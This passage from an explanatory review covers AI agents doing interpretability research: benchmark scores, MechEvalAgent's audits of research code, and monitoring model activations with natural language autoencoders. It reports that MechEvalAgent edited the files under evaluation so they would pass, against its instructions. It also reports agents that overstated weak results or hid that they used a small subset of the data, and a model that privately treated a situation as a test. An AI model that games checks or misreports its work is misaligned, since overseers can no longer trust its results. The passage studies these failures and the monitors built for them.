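The category scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 43 attention heads, and exactly 43 components are aggregators or routers, which suggests that heads always belong to one of these two categories and MLP layers to one of the other three. If so, an agent that answered "aggregator" for every head and "mapper" for every MLP layer, without running anything, would be right 64% of the time, compared with 67% for Qwen3-Coder.

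The description scores are more meaningful. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the lower of the two grades counted. On a sample of 17 components, the models' grades agreed well with those of two human graders. By this measure, even the best agents earned only about 60% of the available marks on circuits that mostly had one or two components.

The models formed hypotheses easily but had trouble testing them, for different reasons. In the sample, the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments but often wrote code that crashed. Claude's code ran reliably, but its experiments tested the hypothesis less directly.

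Known answers also let researchers measure how much the testing helps. When Khan and colleagues removed the stage in which the agent tests its hypothesis, the description score fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, so most of the good descriptions did not need the experiments. They then gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. It relied on observation in 12, and in the other four it guessed from the examples without loading the network.

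Guessing works here because the programs are short and the possible roles are few. When a circuit's true mechanism is unknown, readers cannot tell a lucky guess from a tested explanation unless the agent reports which experiments it ran and which failed. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible.

They also tried their agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. The circuit has 10 components, some of which look important but have little causal effect. Three people compared the agent's descriptions with reference roles the team had established through its own interventions.

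| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description score on the known-answer circuits but got seven of the 10 components wrong here. It often treated a component as a cause because its activity pointed towards the right answer. The InterpBench circuits contain few components of that kind, so they hardly test for this mistake. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, but they show that an AI can score well on the InterpBench circuits and still make mistakes that matter in real circuits.

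### Checking the code behind a claim

Even a well-designed experiment supports a claim about a component's role only if the code does what the paper describes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a set of agents based on Claude Code that reads a study and reruns its code. The agents use a checklist to assess whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether someone else can reproduce the results, and whether the findings hold for another model or new data.

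The evaluation covered 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by agents and 10 from repositories by human researchers. More than 90% had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence. One missing package or one absent significance test is enough for a failure, and the figures don't apply to published research alone.

Some of the problems were serious. One research agent, assigned to replicate the IOI study, concluded that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full data. One of the human repositories lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper,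 and another included a notebook file that would not open.

Human experts used the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them, plus 51 that the experts had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, its average agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%, so reading a paper is a poor substitute for rerunning its code. The comparison is imperfect because the experts were three of the study's authors, and only one of them examined each piece of research. MechEvalAgent also ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which gave it more chances to find real failures but also to raise false alarms.

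In early trials, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to evaluate so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored changes, but still recommend caution. A pass means only that the code runs and matches the written account, so an experiment that cannot distinguish entities from nouns could still pass.

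### From explaining components to monitoring models

Labs have begun to put less effort into explaining whole networks part by part. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where researchers can measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

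One reason is urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss what a model is doing. Investigators also need to know why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. The other reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible.

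Anthropic published a method for such a translation in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activation the description must contain. This resembles the older method of explaining a neuron and predicting its activity from the explanation, except that it covers a whole activation vector and the training improves both models.

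The training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a code in which ordinary words stand for something else. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training, and they helped reveal cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods, but descriptions of new activations still need to be checked.

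These tools are also used to answer a different question from the one about head 9.6. They show what information an activation contains at one moment, but not which component put it there or what later components do with it. That may be enough for monitoring. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
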